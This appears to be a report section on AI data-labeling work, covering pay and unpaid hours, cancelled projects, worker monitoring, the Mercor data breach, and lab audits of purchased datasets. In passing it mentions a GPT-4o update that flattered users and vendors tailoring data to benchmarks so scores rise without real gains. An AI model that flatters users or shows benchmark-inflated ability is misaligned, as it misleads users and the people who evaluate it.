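Hidden AI use is particularly harmful when a lab buys human labels to test an AI judge. Suppose the judge favours long answers by 5 percentage points more than people do. If a third of the "human" labels secretly come from a model with the judge's bias, the lab will measure a gap of only 3.3 points. It will conclude that the judge is less biased than it is, and may use it in place of more people.

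Time pressure can push experts to use AI as well. One retail specialist in 凤凰网's feature on data workers had to write requests that a model couldn't handle. Her time allowance per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her requests harder, and had another chatbot make the wording sound more human. All the vendors in the feature forbid this, because they sell their data as verified human expertise.

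### Pay and unpaid hours

Workers' pay varies widely. Recruiters advertise rates of up to $400 an hour to attorneys, but the median wage was $15 an hour in a survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. At the median of 29 paid hours a week, that comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Unpaid time lowers the real wage. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they received pay for waiting. If a worker has T paid hours at a wage w and U unpaid ones, then

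real hourly pay = w × T / (T + U)

For a worker with the median wage and median paid hours, eight unpaid hours a week reduce effective pay from $15 to $11.76 an hour. Silva notes that on platforms that pay by the task, workers are paid only if the client approves the work. If the client rejected a tenth of this worker's output, effective pay would fall further, to $10.58 an hour. The lab would avoid paying for bad labels, but the worker could also lose money if a reviewer rejected good work by mistake.

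The union's respondents may be worse off than most, given how it recruited them. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, is more favourable, counting 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the US in 2024 and reporting that 84% of the annotators surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree. Those figures are compatible with the union's, because educated people can still have low pay and too few hours.

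Kenya has been a centre of lower-paid labeling work. In January 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the vendor Sama $12.50 an hour for labeling violent and sexual text, while workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Workers therefore received 11% to 16% of the rate, compared with about two-thirds at Mercor in 2026. Sama said its rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checks and team leaders.

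More recent data don't show a clear improvement. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) uses 57 survey responses that the organisation collected with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. In the month before the survey, men earned an average of about $200 from their main employer or platform, and women about $170. A man who earned $200 in a month of 45-hour weeks would have made about $1 an hour. But some respondents worked for several platforms, and the averages don't adjust for hours, so the survey can't show whether hourly pay has fallen since 2023.

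After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover living expenses and work costs such as internet access. The women also worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. The sample had fewer than 30 people of each sex, so one person's answer changes these percentages by more than three points.

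Kenyan workers are better organised than in 2023. The Data Labelers Association has 1,100 members, and its representatives say that the vendor CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. But Meta has ended its contract with Sama, and more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs. In a survey conducted during those layoffs, nine in ten respondents worried about their future, which the timing may partly explain.

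*Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, describes similar problems across South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. It attributes the growth of outsourced data work there to scarce jobs, high youth unemployment and weak regulation. Workers with few alternatives are less able to refuse a bad contract, so vendors can more easily shift risk onto them.

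### Cancelled projects, monitoring and harmful content

When a lab changes its plans, contractors can lose their income within days. 凤凰网's feature draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, most under false names. Katya, the writer on a Mercor project mentioned earlier, had worked for two days when the project stopped. A manager cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat. A later project was almost the same but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find requests that the model failed.

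Almost all of the workers said their projects had become more demanding while allowing less time and paying less. One screenwriter waited five weeks for a project whose managers kept saying it was about to start. The reporter chose whom to interview, so these accounts can't show how often projects end early. But they consistently describe an arrangement in which labs can stop buying at short notice and vendors don't pay contractors to wait.

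Even the vendors have little security. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Silva reports that Appen then had to cut costs by $13.5 million and dismiss at least 100 employees. The number of affected contractors is unknown. A year earlier, US workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted greater efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers, so it was not simply replacing people with AI.

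Vendors cannot easily see how good a label is, so they monitor the workers. At Mercor, software called Insightful records what contractors do on their computers. Vendors say they need such software to record hours accurately and catch people who use AI. But it measures activity, and careful reading can look like inactivity. A television writer told 凤凰网 that he switched the software off while reading instructions to appear faster, and kept working without pay when he passed the time limit. The vendor's records would then understate how long the task took, which could lead managers to set even shorter limits.

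Some workers must also read or watch disturbing material. Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. It also said its hourly rates are at least the local minimum wage. The right to stop is less useful to a worker who needs the money, especially if stopping means an unpaid wait for another task.

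AI feedback can spare people from judging this material, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for constitutional AI. But workers who have no other job available would lose their income.

Silva compares vendors' assurances with assessments by Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin. Fairwork had rated four of the 30 companies, all below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen replied that it has since introduced rates at least equal to local minimum wages, while Scale AI called parts of Fairwork's method too subjective. Amazon pointed to standards that require its suppliers to treat workers with dignity and provide safe conditions.

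### The Mercor breach

Monitoring also creates a store of personal data that attackers can steal. In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program that connects software to AI models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM on 27 March, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint that dates the intrusion to around 24 March.

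The attackers took about four terabytes of data, according to court filings and the hackers' own claims. Roughly three terabytes were recorded interviews and identity documents. The rest included a 211-gigabyte database of user records and 939 gigabytes of source code. The theft may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers.

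Labs faced a different danger, because Mercor's files may have revealed how they choose data, instruct labelers and train models. Meta still hadn't resumed work with Mercor by July, according to 茄子. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. The harm to contractors is harder to undo, because they can't change their faces or easily get new Social Security numbers, whereas a lab can change its methods or vendor. Contractors may also lose paid work when a project is suspended, even though the breach wasn't their fault.

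Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action in a federal court in northern California on 1 April. She alleges that Mercor failed to protect people's data, including by not requiring a second proof of identity at login, according to ComplianceHub. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* counted at least four class actions, whose claims included negligence and breach of implied contract.

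*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports at least seven lawsuits against Mercor by late April. Some go beyond the data breach and allege that Mercor shared background checks and data from workers' computers with others and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor said it strongly disputes these "speculative claims". No court appears to have ruled on them by early December 2026.

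The breach doesn't seem to have done Mercor much financial harm so far, since its revenue kept growing even without Meta. If the lawsuits fail or end in small settlements, contractors will have borne most of the lasting risk.

### Users and people outside the contract

A lab and its vendor can agree on prices, quality checks and refunds, but the people who use the finished model have no say. If a hurried labeler prefers an answer that wrongly reassures people about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, the labeler may still meet the target time and the vendor may still get paid. A user who follows similar advice from the model could be injured without learning that a label contributed.

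Labs may check too little because they don't bear all the harm. Suppose a $10,000 review lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 5%. If the flaw would cost the lab $100,000 in repairs and lost customers, the review saves the lab $5,000 on average, so it isn't worth buying for the lab alone. If the flaw would also cost users $1 million, the review saves the lab and its users $55,000 on average, which is more than its price. These numbers are invented, but the same gap exists whenever users can't make the lab pay for their losses.

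Users have some influence because they can complain or leave, but this works best for faults they notice. A person who gets a plausible but false medical answer may never complain, and some users may reward flattery, as they seem to have done with GPT-4o. A lab can therefore protect its reputation by responding to users' reactions without learning about the most harmful errors.

Other people's records may end up in a training set. 虎嗅网 reports that vendors buy the internal files of bankrupt or restructured companies to build realistic office simulations. One vendor looks for companies that once had about 100 employees, whose emails, chats and business records show how the organisation worked. Those employees were writing to their colleagues, and the company may have no staff left to object when it sells the files.

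Katya's second project at Mercor shows a milder version of this problem. She rated conversations between a chatbot and what appeared to be real users in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. These users may have accepted terms that allow such reviews, but they probably didn't expect a stranger to grade their chats.

### Audits, training trials and blacklists

Labs have started to judge a dataset by its effect on a model instead of by its appearance. They train two copies of the model, one with the new data and one without, and compare the scores, a test researchers call an ablation. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese labs now calculate the return on their purchases this way and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be disordered.

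A training trial can catch padding that a reviewer would miss, but it needs a large test. If a model solves about half of 500 test tasks, chance alone can produce a 6-percentage-point difference between two equally good copies. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about 4,800 tasks in each group, though testing both copies on the same tasks reduces that number. A lab with a small test could reject useful data or pay for useless data. Z Finance says one lab may praise a dataset that another finds worthless. This could reflect noise or real differences between the labs' models.

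Vendors can also tailor their data to the test. According to Z Finance, some publish a very hard benchmark, wait for labs to do badly on it, and then sell data that closely resembles its questions. Scores rise, so the data passes the trial, but the model may not be much better at anything else. Labels that teach flattery could also pass if the test doesn't measure it.

Blacklists give vendors a strong reason to deliver good work and are probably the best defence against deliberate fraud. But they don't compensate the students who earned 1.5 yuan per item or distinguish them from whoever ran the scripts. If a lab drops a vendor, the vendor's careful labelers lose work along with the careless ones. A lab could reduce this unfairness by requiring vendors to identify subcontractors and pay a minimum rate, which would also leave more money for careful work.

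Some labs may prefer to know less about their suppliers. A person who manages data purchases for leading Chinese labs told Z Finance that outside vendors serve as intermediaries for work that is borderline under copyright and privacy law. According to Silva, Google and Meta have told courts that their vendors, not they, are responsible as employers. One platform that Google used required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. Such terms make it harder for workers to recover their losses from the companies with the most money, without improving the labels.

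| Party | Main risks | Protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Useless labels, a worse model, leaked methods | Checks, training trials, several vendors, blacklists | Industry accounts from Z Finance and 虎嗅网 |
| Vendor | Loss of a large client, lawsuits | Monitoring, flexible contracts, confidentiality agreements | Company statements that Silva cites, and court complaints |
| Subcontractor | Rejection or exclusion by the company above it | A margin on each item, low piece rates | One Chinese order, from unnamed sources |
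| Worker | Unpaid hours, rejected work, cancelled projects, harmful content, stolen data | Minimum-wage promises, support services, unions, class actions | Surveys of 160 people in the US and 57 in Kenya, more than 30 interviews, unproven claims in lawsuits |
| User | False, harmful or flattering answers | Complaints, changing products, the lab's own tests | The GPT-4o update, but no count of injuries from bad labels |
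| People whose records enter the data | Loss of privacy | Privacy law, if they discover the use | Reports that vendors buy company files |
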